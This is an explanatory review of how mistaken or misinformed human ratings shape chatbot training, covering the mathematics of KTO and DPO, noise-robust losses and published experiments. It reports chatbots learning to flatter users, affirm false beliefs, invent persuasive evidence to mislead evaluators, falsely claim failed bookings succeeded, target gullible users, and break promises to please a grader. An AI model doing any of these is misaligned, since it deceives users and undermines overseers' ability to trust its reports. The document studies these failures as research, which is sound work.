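Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement with a false belief by taking factual questions from existing benchmarks and adding pressure from the user. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that the answer is probably yes. In other prompts, the user challenges an answer by asking the chatbot whether it is sure.

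For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under hidden instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to put accuracy first. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with between about 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers written to support the user had a higher average reward than those written to put accuracy first. This share was similar for all three models, regardless of size.

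The researchers next checked whether these measurements predicted behaviour. They split the prompts into those where the reward favoured agreement and those where it favoured correction, then applied best-of-*N* selection to answers from a different language model. As *N* grew, the selected answers agreed with the user's mistake more often in the first group and less often in the second, as the theory predicts. A chatbot that had gone through full reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

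In the second test, the same reward model both sorted the prompts and selected the answers, so the test is less demanding than it may appear. It still shows that a reward gap measured on one chatbot's answers can predict what will happen to another's. The researchers themselves raise a different objection to the 30–40% figure. Instructions to support the user may produce warmer, less hedged prose, and the reward models may have rewarded that style more than the agreement.

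Like the datasets of human comparisons, the experiment can't separate shared misconceptions from deference to the user. A similar test with neutral questions would come closer to measuring learned false beliefs.

Still, reward models of this kind favoured the correction on most prompts, even when the user pushed against it. Human ratings evidently contain much accurate information, and their errors cluster on particular questions. For those questions, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, which requires an independent way to recognise when the user is wrong.

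### Training directly on ratings

KTO does without a reward model. For each rated answer, it calculates an implied reward,

*h* = ln(new probability / base probability),

which is positive if training has made the answer more likely. It then compares *h* with a reference point *z*, an estimate of how far the model as a whole has drifted. If thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have equal weight, which Ethayarajh and colleagues call loss-neutral, the loss is

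- 1 − σ((*h* − *z*)/*k*) for a thumbs-up
- 1 − σ((*z* − *h*)/*k*) for a thumbs-down

Here σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*u*)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

Ethayarajh and colleagues worked out what happens when raters contradict each other. Suppose that 60% of comparisons favour F over T and 40% favour T over F. Split into separate labels for KTO, these comparisons give F 60% thumbs-up and T 40%. The total loss for the question is then

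1 − 0.2 × σ((*h*_F − *z*)/*k*) + 0.2 × σ((*h*_T − *z*)/*k*).

This keeps falling as F becomes more likely and T less likely, so the ideal KTO policy always gives F, however rarely the base policy gave it. A 51–49 split reduces the coefficient from 0.2 to 0.02 but doesn't change the ideal policy.

DPO, the direct method for comparisons, has a different optimum. It multiplies the base odds of F by (0.6/0.4)^*k*, so the result still depends on how likely F was before training. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that a β of 0.1, which corresponds to *k* = 10, worked best for DPO in most settings. With *k* = 10, the odds of F rise by a factor of about 58. This raises a 10% probability of F to 87%, but a 1% probability to only 37%.

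Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this an advantage of KTO, since DPO can leave a chatbot more likely to give the answer that only a minority preferred. It is an advantage if the majority is right. But when most raters share a false belief and the base policy is more accurate than they are, DPO preserves some of that accuracy because its result depends on the starting point, while the ideal KTO policy preserves none.

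#### When both answers have more thumbs-up than thumbs-down

The theorem applies to labels that mirror each other, so that T gets a thumbs-down every time F gets a thumbs-up. Ratings from a thumbs button rarely follow this pattern. In the example with approval rates of 66% and 54%, both answers have more thumbs-up than thumbs-down, so the KTO loss pushes the probability of both upwards. If they are the only possible answers, one probability can rise only if the other falls, and the result is a compromise.

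F's net approval is 66 − 34 = 32 points and T's is 54 − 46 = 8 points. If each answer has the same number of ratings and *k* is 10, the two pulls balance when the chatbot gives F about 80% of the time. If T has nine times as many ratings as F, because the base policy gave T nine times as often, they balance when the chatbot gives F about 31% of the time. These figures treat the S-shaped curve as nearly straight, which is accurate for the modest changes here.

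The number of ratings on each answer therefore matters in KTO, while a separate reward model with enough data would learn the same approval rates in both cases. A false answer gains in either version, even when T has far more ratings. A developer who collected extra ratings on F, perhaps because of complaints, could unintentionally make the model more likely to give it if most of the new raters approved.

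#### Why KTO's tolerance of bad labels does not help

Ethayarajh and colleagues also proved that KTO largely ignores ratings on answers whose implied reward is very high or very low. The size of each update is proportional to

σ(*u*) × (1 − σ(*u*)), where *u* = (*h* − *z*)/*k*.

This factor is 0.25 when *u* is zero, about 0.10 when *u* is 2 or −2, and below 0.01 when *u* is 5 or −5. The researchers suggest that it protects against mislabelled data. If training has already made an answer extremely unlikely, a thumbs-up on it may well be a mistake, and KTO will barely change the model in response. They acknowledge that the model may also ignore ratings that are correct but hard to learn from.

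This gives no protection at the start of training. The chatbot is still identical to the base policy, so every answer has an implied reward of zero and the factor is at its maximum. A thumbs-up on F therefore has full influence, and if most raters approve F, the early updates make the chatbot more likely to give it.

Later in training, the factor depends on how far training has moved an answer, not on whether the answer is true. If training has made F far more likely, a new thumbs-down from a well-informed rater will have less effect than it would have had at the beginning. The mechanism meant to reduce the effect of mistaken ratings could therefore also reduce the effect of a rating that corrects them.

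### Why methods for noisy labels fail

Researchers know that ratings contain mistakes, and several have altered the training loss to tolerate them. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each comparison has a fixed probability ε, below one half, of recording the wrong winner. They replace the ordinary DPO loss with

((1 − ε) × loss for the recorded winner − ε × loss for the recorded loser) / (1 − 2ε).

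If the flips are random, this correction gives the right loss on average. Suppose raters prefer T in two-thirds of comparisons, but 20% of the labels then flip by accident. T wins 60% of the recorded comparisons, and the correction restores its share to 67%.

The calculation runs the same way when F is the answer with 60%. For any observed share *s*, the corrected share is

(*s* − ε) / (1 − 2ε),

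which is always further from one half than *s*. The method assumes that random mistakes have diluted a preference that was originally stronger. If F's 60% comes from a shared false belief, the correction raises it to 67% and makes the error worse.

An older approach, conservative DPO, moves the share towards one half instead. It trains on a weighted mixture of the recorded label and its opposite, which in this example treats F's share as 56%. With *k* = 10, the ideal results are:

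| Method (assuming ε = 0.2) | Share used for F | F after training, from 10% | F after training, from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 60% | 87% | 37% |
| Conservative DPO | 56% | 55% | 10% |
| Robust DPO | 67% | 99% | 91% |

Conservative DPO still moves the chatbot towards F. It does the least damage here only because it learns less from every comparison, including the accurate ones.

Choosing a better value of ε would not solve the problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide that recommends the robust loss for noisy data, suggests that values from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real datasets. Those may be reasonable averages, but the error rate on the question about colds is 0.6, outside the range the method allows. Chowdhury and colleagues propose tuning ε by cross-validation, which means checking how well the trained model predicts comparisons held back from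 training. If the same raters made the held-back comparisons, a model that has learned their false belief will predict those comparisons well.

#### Errors that run in one direction

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, drop the assumption that mistakes are equally likely in both directions. Their method uses a loss ℓ for which ℓ(*m*) + ℓ(−*m*) is always the same constant *K*, where *m* is the reward margin in favour of the better answer. If a label is wrong with probability ε, the average loss is

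(1 − ε) × ℓ(*m*) + ε × ℓ(−*m*) = (1 − 2ε) × ℓ(*m*) + ε*K*.

When ε is below one half, this is a positive multiple of the correct loss plus a constant, so the reward model that performs best on the noisy labels also performs best on clean ones. When ε is above one half, the multiple is negative, so a model that ranks the answers in reverse order scores best on the noisy labels.

The one-sided errors in this method also depend only on whether the better answer comes first or second in the pair, so randomly swapping the two answers makes the errors symmetrical. A false belief about antibiotics affects ratings of F in either position, so swapping the answers doesn't correct for it. Nishimori and colleagues' guarantee that the chatbot will improve depends on their explicit assumption that people choose the truly better answer more than half the time. That assumption fails when a majority shares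 a false belief.

#### A test with systematic errors

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared random and systematic errors by training a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on Anthropic's public comparisons, with some of the labels reversed. They chose which labels to reverse either at random or by the length of the answers. Choosing by length made shorter answers falsely appear better.

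They tested ordinary DPO alongside Dr.DPO, a method from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) that is meant to withstand unreliable data, and their own method, GAPO. GAPO makes a small, unfavourable change to the model and gives less weight to comparisons whose margin collapses as a result. The scores show how often each trained model picked the better answer in a test set:

| Labels reversed | DPO | Dr.DPO | GAPO |
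|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 20%, at random | 62.9% | 64.2% | 64.9% |
| 40%, at random | 57.0% | 58.8% | 59.8% |
| 20%, by length | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| 40%, by length | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

Dr.DPO handled random errors better than ordinary DPO did. But when 40% of labels were reversed based on length, its accuracy fell to 44.9%, which is worse than guessing and about seven points below ordinary DPO. This is probably because a consistent bias looks like a real pattern, so a method that discounts labels that don't fit the pattern ends up discounting the accurate ones.

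Individual figures are somewhat unreliable. DPO scored lower with 10% of labels reversed by length than with 20%, which suggests that chance played a part. But the difference between the effects of random and systematic errors is much larger than that, and it appears for all three methods. A preference for short answers pushes many labels in the same direction, as a shared false belief would, although it is not a factual belief.

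GAPO did better than the other methods at moderate levels of systematic error, and it doesn't need an estimate of the error rate. But it doesn't reliably identify wrong labels. In a separate check with 20% of labels reversed at random, the labels were reversed in 30.1% of the comparisons it weighted least and 16.9% of those it weighted most, so most of the comparisons it discounted were labeled correctly.

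Training methods designed to handle random errors, such as careless clicks, reduce the harm from them but don't eliminate it. *CompassDPO* (2026) randomly reversed up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset and found that conservative and robust DPO slowed the decline in performance, but it still dropped noticeably.

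## Experiments on training with mistaken or unrepresentative raters

In theory, mistaken ratings can make a false answer more common. Checking this in practice requires training models on flawed ratings and then testing them. Several teams have run experiments close to this, using invented facts, simulated users, hurried evaluators and raters from different social groups.

### Whether ratings can change factual answers

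In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested the common view that training on ratings affects a chatbot's tone and manners but not its factual knowledge. They trained an open model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 rated answers, mainly using KTO. Ordinary public data made up 90% of the examples. In the other 10%, the ratings favoured claims about things the researchers had invented, such as an animal called a wag.

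After training, the model chose the invented claims in 97% of multiple-choice trials and gave them in 93% of its answers to open questions. Its score on a short test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a developer who relied on such a test would have missed the problem.

Nobody had written about wags before, so the model almost certainly did not learn these claims in pre-training. This is good evidence that about 200 one-bit labels can change what a model presents as fact.

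Conditions were unusually favourable, though, and Hillel and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound. They put the examples straight into the training set, no rater contradicted the claims, and the model had no prior knowledge of wags that conflicted with them. If the claims were about antibiotics, a real pool would include people who know the facts, and the base policy would already have learned from many correct explanations.

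### Answers that convince without being correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two models of about 7 billion parameters on tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The team then had 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judge answers to a sample of 250 questions per task. Readers had three minutes for each answer and programmers had ten.

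For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments about similar passages and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. A pilot study had shown that people checked programs in much the same way.

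Approval rose in all three cases, while accuracy hardly changed. The last two columns of the table cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
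| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators put in at least as much effort after training. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code. But the output had become harder to judge. When the reading model was wrong, it invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for its choice than before training. In one programming example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator thought of, but only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test an evaluator wrote.

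With the first reward model, readers' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than guessing. If errors were independent and equally likely on every question, Condorcet's theorem would imply that the majority of a large panel was almost always right before training and almost always wrong afterwards. A developer who collected a second round of ratings, on the trained model's answers, would therefore get worse data than in the first round, even from the same people.

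The researchers also checked whether their training procedure was at fault. They retrained the models, rewarding only correct output, and had people judge answers to 160 of the questions. This time accuracy rose, and wrongly accepted answers increased much less. The models seem to have learned to persuade because of the imperfect reward, not because of reinforcement learning itself.

These evaluators made mistakes because they had little time and the errors were subtle. They did not share a false belief, since they had no opinion about a passage they had never read. In the case of antibiotics, many raters already believe the false answer, so it needs less clever argument to support it.

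### Simulated users with thumbs buttons

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) came closest to training a chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but language models played the users. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to behave safely. They let it talk to the simulated users, trained it on the resulting ratings with KTO, and repeated this several times.

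In the conversations, users asked a chatbot therapist to approve of a harmful habit, asked whether to try something risky, asked political questions that revealed their own views, or wanted help with a booking. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four situations. For example, the therapist encouraged the habits, and the political chatbot agreed with even extreme opinions.

The booking conversations are the most relevant to factual error. The booking tool always failed, but users could not see this and tended to give a thumbs-down when the chatbot admitted it. The chatbot learned to tell them the booking had gone through. As with antibiotics, users approved a false statement because they did not know the truth, though the cause here was missing information rather than a prior belief.

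In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad answers. The researchers then made the therapy conversations more realistic by dividing users into a gullible group, who rewarded harmful encouragement, and an independent group, who did not. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to recognise them from details in their background, encouraged their harmful habits, and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

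The chatbot's reward depended on the user it was talking to, so it could earn the most by treating this 2% of users differently from the other 98%. If a majority vote had chosen one answer for everybody, the 98% would have outvoted the 2%. Thumbs ratings could similarly teach a chatbot to agree with people whose questions reveal a belief that antibiotics cure colds, and to correct everyone else. Test questions that don't reveal the user's beliefs would miss this sycophancy.

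Williams and colleagues point out that using paid raters limits this kind of targeting, because the chatbot usually has no information about who will judge an answer and so can only learn what works on average across the pool.

Standard tests did not reliably detect the problem. When 2% of users were gullible, the trained chatbot scored the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data helped little, even when it made up 75% of the training set. When another language model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped falsely reporting that bookings had succeeded but learned to talk users out of making them.

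The experiment's main weakness is its use of simulated user feedback. The researchers argue that the simulated reactions only need to resemble those of a small minority, given the result when that minority was 2% of users. They also found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. Still, the experiment shows what a chatbot can learn from such ratings but doesn't establish how often real users give them.

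#### When users thank a chatbot for a failure

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) followed similar training over a longer period. It used two small language models, with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, as assistants to simulated users. Each assistant attempted 30 tasks a day, and each night Kongsilp trained it on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successful. The 127 runs lasted from two weeks to a simulated year.

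In one version, a separate model judged success from the user's reaction. This worked fairly well for online shopping, where the user could see what the assistant had bought. In four of five runs, the assistant for two weeks performed similarly to one trained on the true outcomes, though it declined later. In a customer-service test, users could see the conversation but not the company's database. The model interpreted their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant.

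Across 97 two-week shopping runs, the assistant generally ended up worse when failures made up a larger share of the accepted attempts. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The comparison doesn't prove that the failures caused the decline, because a worse assistant also produces more failures to accept.

The customer-service result also shows that measuring satisfaction more accurately has limits, because even a perfect measure of users' reactions cannot provide information that the users lacked. If someone thanks a chatbot for a false answer about antibiotics, confirming that the thanks were sincere does not help the developer discover that the answer was false.

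### Models trained on different groups' ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, trained models on ratings from real people with different backgrounds. The 1,095 participants, from the United States and Germany, each rated answers to five prompts about gender-related subjects. They scored each answer on five qualities, including toxicity, helpfulness and emotional awareness, which gave 27,375 ratings.

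Men rated the answers as less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as more emotionally aware than liberals did. The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train separate models on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. They repeated each comparison with seven base models of 1 billion to 14 billion parameters.

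The choice of raters had a consistent but small effect. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about five percentage points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and the gap between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was similar. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Each effect was limited to the quality being rated. For example, training on women's toxicity ratings had no significant effect on emotional awareness.

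The language model GPT-4o-mini assigned these scores, which agreed with experts' judgments 85% of the time. A higher score means that GPT-4o-mini rated a model as more emotionally aware, by standards that may be closer to those of some groups than others.

Members of the same group also disagreed with each other about toxicity, with agreement scores of only 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 would be perfect. Groups divided by a factual belief would differ much more sharply on the relevant questions, so a model trained on ratings from people who all believe antibiotics cure colds might change by far more than five points on that subject.

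Ali and colleagues also varied how they recorded and combined the ratings. Training on a five-point scale reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their measure, compared with 0.198 for a binary version of the same ratings. Keeping every rater's judgment also reduced it by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for a majority vote and 0.039 for keeping only unanimous ratings.

These differences may come partly from the amount of data. The binary version left out all neutral ratings, and a majority vote reduces 5,475 individual ratings to at most one verdict for each of 1,761 answers. The results support keeping more detail about how people judge toxicity, but the experiment did not test factual accuracy.

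### Errors that come from pre-training

A chatbot that claims antibiotics cure colds may have learned the error from its raters or from its pre-training text, some of which was written by people with the same misconception. TruthfulQA, a 2021 paper that introduced a benchmark of questions many people answer wrongly, uses the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that a model learns by imitating human text. A model can give such an answer before anyone has rated its output.

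In research on sycophancy, too, Williams and colleagues still considered it somewhat unclear in 2024 how much of the behavior came from reinforcement learning and how much was already present after pre-training.

Testing a model only before and after it trains on ratings can miss part of the raters' influence. Suppose a base policy gives a particular false answer 20% of the time, and still does after training on ratings from misinformed people. The ratings would appear to have had no effect. But if ratings from well-informed people would have reduced the rate to 2%, the misinformed raters preserved an error that better raters would have mostly removed.

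A proper control therefore needs at least two copies of the same base policy. One learns from people who hold the false belief and the other from people who don't, while the questions, candidate answers, number of ratings and training settings stay the same. Any consistent difference between the trained models then comes from the raters, since both copies had the same pre-training. If F starts at 20%, the possible results include:

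| F after training by misinformed raters | F after training by informed raters | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | The ratings had no effect, and the error comes from pre-training |
| 20% | 2% | Misinformed raters preserved an existing error |
| 50% | 2% | Misinformed raters made an existing error more common |
| 50% | 50% | Something unrelated to the belief, such as a confident tone, favoured F |

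A third copy, trained on the same ratings after a random shuffle, would show how much the answers change through further training alone. The researchers would also need to match the two groups of raters for education and other characteristics, or the difference might reflect how carefully each group reads, for example.

Existing experiments include parts of this design. Wen and colleagues trained copies of the same starting model on an imperfect reward and a correct one. Ali and colleagues gave copies of the same models to different groups of raters, but selected the groups by demographics and measured toxicity and emotional awareness. Hillel and colleagues largely avoided the problem by using invented facts.

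Experiments with invented facts miss a feature of real misconceptions, which tend to be common both among raters and in pre-training text. The two sources can reinforce each other, since raters can reward F only when the base policy sometimes gives it. An experiment on antibiotics is therefore harder to interpret than one on wags, but it is closer to what happens in a real chatbot.

### Learning the truth or the raters' opinion

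Suppose a pool of raters is right about 95% of questions and wrong about the rest. A model could learn to say either what is true or what the raters believe. Both strategies earn approval on the 95%, but only saying what the raters believe earns approval on the other 5%.

Whether a model has learned to say what is true or what its raters believe matters most on questions that nobody rated. If the raters were wrong about colds, a model that had learned to say what is true might repeat that mistake but still answer correctly about flu. A model that had learned the raters' opinions would probably get flu wrong too, along with other subjects on which it could predict their mistakes.

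#### Weak supervisors and strong students

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) studied this choice with language models in place of human raters. A small model, the supervisor, labelled examples, and a larger model, the student, learned from the labels. The measure of success was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered,

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy),

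where the ceiling is the accuracy of the larger model when it learns from correct labels. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 90%, a student that reaches 66% has recovered 0.2 of the gap.

Students often did better than their supervisors, but how much better depended on the kind of mistakes in the labels. In one test on science questions, the researchers trained simple students on two equally accurate sets of labels, one with errors the student could reproduce exactly and the other with random errors. Students copied the reproducible errors and hardly improved on their supervisors. They largely ignored the random errors and became much more accurate than their labels.

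The researchers also made copying trivial by adding the supervisor's opinion to each prompt. Students then recovered on average only 0.002 of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. If the supervisor scored 60% and the ceiling was 90%, a student would score about 60% with the opinion in the prompt and 66% on the original tasks. An extra training term that encouraged students to trust their own confident predictions raised the recovered share to about 0.8 on the original tasks, but only to 0.046 when the prompt included the supervisor's opinion.

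Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did. The researchers warn that their results may be too optimistic, because the errors came from small language models and may be hard for even a powerful student to predict. A large model is probably good at predicting human misconceptions, which are common in pre-training text. Ordinary training also worked relatively poorly when the student had to predict people's preferences between chatbot answers, the task closest to learning from raters.

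Students often learned the correct pattern at first, then began to fit the supervisor's errors as training continued. On a selection of language tasks, stopping training at the best point recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap. But the researchers needed the correct answers to find that point, and a developer who had those could train on them directly.

#### Why a less accurate pool can be a better teacher

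According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest. The paper shows mathematically, in a simplified setting, that the best supervisor for a given student depends on more than the supervisor's accuracy.

The same could be true of rater pools. Suppose one pool gives wrong ratings 20% of the time because of careless clicks, and another gives wrong ratings 10% of the time because its members share misconceptions about medicine. With enough data, a model could filter out the careless clicks and learn the correct answers from the first pool, but it would learn the misconceptions from the second. A developer who compared only the pools' average accuracy would mistakenly choose the second.

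Methods for helping students resist bad labels have improved, but *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that earlier students still fell short of models trained on correct labels. It treats the problem as deciding which of the supervisor's labels to trust. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) points out that most earlier research assumed clean data, while real supervisors and datasets often have systematic biases. It proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. That could help when the student's confident answers tend to be correct, but a model may confidently repeat a misconception that was common in its pre-training text.

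#### Knowledge that a model does not express

A model trained to repeat a falsehood may still contain the information needed to answer correctly. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes 96 models trained to give correct answers when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and systematically wrong ones when Bob did. In the addition task, for instance, the models accepted a sum in prompts with Bob's name only if its first digit was one too high.

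The researchers then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity while it processes a question. They trained the probes on prompts with Alice's name and tested whether they could identify correct answers in prompts with Bob's. On average, the best method recovered 89% of the difference in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, or 75% when the test questions were harder than the training questions. The models still represented the correct answers internally after learning to give Bob's wrong ones.

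The results from Mallen and colleagues might not carry over to a chatbot with misinformed raters. They trained each model on both correct and wrong answers, so it had to distinguish them. A chatbot doesn't get separate training for a misinformed Bob and a well-informed Alice. If most raters reward the same wrong answer whatever the context, training puts less pressure on the chatbot to preserve the distinction. The probes also had to be trained on questions with known answers.

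Finding the truth inside a model is harder without correct labels. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that use either no correct labels or labels only for much easier questions. In one test, political statements varied in both truth and political leaning, and most methods picked up the leaning even when the prompt asked about truth. In another, accuracy on mathematics problems fell when the prompt included a character who agreed with one of the solutions.

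None of the methods worked reliably on these datasets, and combining several of them helped only partly. Such methods could also detect what most people believe instead of what is true. For example, a developer who looked inside a chatbot for its real view on antibiotics might find its representation of public opinion.

#### Following the grader

A chatbot might also learn the more general rule of doing whatever it predicts will earn a good rating. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

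The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the automated grader that scored its work rewarded finishing a task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

The version from late in the run broke its promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The earlier version did so 40% and 24% of the time. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's behaviour depended much more on what it believed about its grader.

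The test concerned promises and an automated grader rather than factual questions and human raters, and OpenAI's released models go through further training. But the method would suit the question about raters well. Researchers could give one copy of a chatbot documents stating that its raters think antibiotics cure colds, and another copy documents stating that its raters think they don't. The documents would have to leave out any evidence about whether antibiotics cure colds. If the two copies then answered medical questions differently, the chatbot would be following the raters' opinion. If both kept giving the same false answer, it would more likely have learned the claim as a fact.

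### The missing experiment

No study found so far has trained a model on ratings from real people selected because a test showed they held a particular false belief. Shapira and colleagues measured how reward models respond to users' errors but did not test what the original raters believed, and Meta trained on "love" reactions from people whose beliefs were also unknown. The size of the effect in a real chatbot is therefore uncertain.

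Such an experiment looks feasible. If 27% of adults believe that antibiotics cure viral infections, researchers would need to quiz about 740 people to find 200 who do, about half as many as took part in PRISM. They could match these people with 200 others who know that antibiotics don't cure viral infections, have both groups rate the same answers, and train several copies of a small open model on each set of ratings. They would need several copies because two training runs on identical data can give somewhat different results.

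The researchers could then ask neutral questions about colds, flu and viral sore throats, including some that neither group had rated. If the model repeated only the rated false claims more often, the misinformed raters would have taught it particular false answers. If it also made more related errors on the unrated questions, it would have learned a broader misconception. The strongest sign that it had learned to imitate its raters would be an increase in unrelated false claims that the quiz had found many of them believed.

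## User ratings in deployed chatbots

Companies that run chatbots collect ratings from far more users than researchers could recruit for an experiment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each published an account of how such ratings affected a model, or of the conversations that received them. None of them tested what its raters believed, so these accounts can't replace the missing experiment.

### OpenAI's update to GPT-4o

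In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. For each update, the company tests many small changes to the training separately and then combines the promising ones in a single model. The April changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

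Before its release, the update generally scored well on OpenAI's standard evaluations. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of users given the new version with those of users on the old one, people who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers worried about its tone and style or said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and none of the tests before launch measured it. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to the testers' concerns and released the update.

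The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, this behaviour had led OpenAI to change the model's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday the company began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

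OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. The company believes that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI has no evidence that it does so in general. The thumbs reward is therefore a plausible but unproven contributor. Isolating its effect would require comparing versions with and without it, and OpenAI's published account includes no such comparison.

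Simple arithmetic shows how changes that are harmless individually could do damage together. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer one point below a frank one, while newer signals score it two points above. If the newer signals have a share *w* of the total weight, the flattering answer leads by

2*w* − (1 − *w*) = 3*w* − 1.

The frank answer still leads by 0.4 points at a weight of 20%, but the flattering one leads by 0.2 at 40%. Two changes that each moved 20% of the weight to such signals would therefore pass when tested separately but fail when combined. These numbers are only an illustration, because OpenAI has not said what weights it used.

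The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because OpenAI had trained the model partly on user approval and then judged it partly on the same basis. Thumbs ratings are among the measures the company uses in such tests. If people press thumbs-up when a chatbot agrees with them, training makes agreement more common and the model then scores better on the test. The test correctly showed that users liked the model, but OpenAI needed to know whether the model deserved their approval.

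In this episode, ChatGPT became more agreeable. OpenAI did not report that it had also become more likely to state a specific falsehood, such as that antibiotics cure colds, to people who had expressed no opinion. Someone who asked a neutral question may have received the same correct answer as the week before.

The company promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about personality, reliability or hallucination (the invention of false information) block a release even when A/B test results are good. A sycophancy test would not detect a learned false belief, but a hallucination test might if it included questions the public often gets wrong.

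### What Claude's users approved

*Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic's January 2026 study of its chatbot Claude, addresses false beliefs more directly. Researchers sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Clicking either thumb shares the full text of a conversation with Anthropic, so the researchers could use a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, to classify what had happened in each one.

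One category, "reality distortion potential", covers conversations that could lead the user to form distorted beliefs. The potential is mild if the chatbot fails to correct a mistaken statistic, moderate if it validates questionable beliefs, and severe if it confirms a delusion or fabricates information. Anthropic gives the example of a user who fears a rare disease because of very general symptoms. If Claude confirmed the self-diagnosis without caveats, the potential would be classified as severe. Agreeing that antibiotics cure colds would probably count as at least moderate.

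Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher approval rate than the average rated conversation. So did conversations in which users handed moral judgments to the chatbot, and those in which they handed it personal decisions. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so it isn't simply due to users giving more thumbs-up in conversations about relationships than in ones about software.

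The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. Approval was again above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they appeared to have made a judgment or taken an action that did not fit their own values. Many in the latter group expressed regret. Users can evidently mark down advice once they discover it was bad. Someone who sends an ex-partner a message written by a chatbot may learn within minutes that it was a mistake, but a person who takes antibiotics for a cold will usually get better anyway and may never have a reason to change the rating.

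Part of this contrast comes from the method. Remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" counted as signs that a user had adopted a belief, and a user who writes that is probably pleased with the conversation. Users who express regret are likewise more likely to give a thumbs-down. The result is still informative about training data, because a developer who relied on thumbs ratings would treat a grateful but misinformed user as a success.

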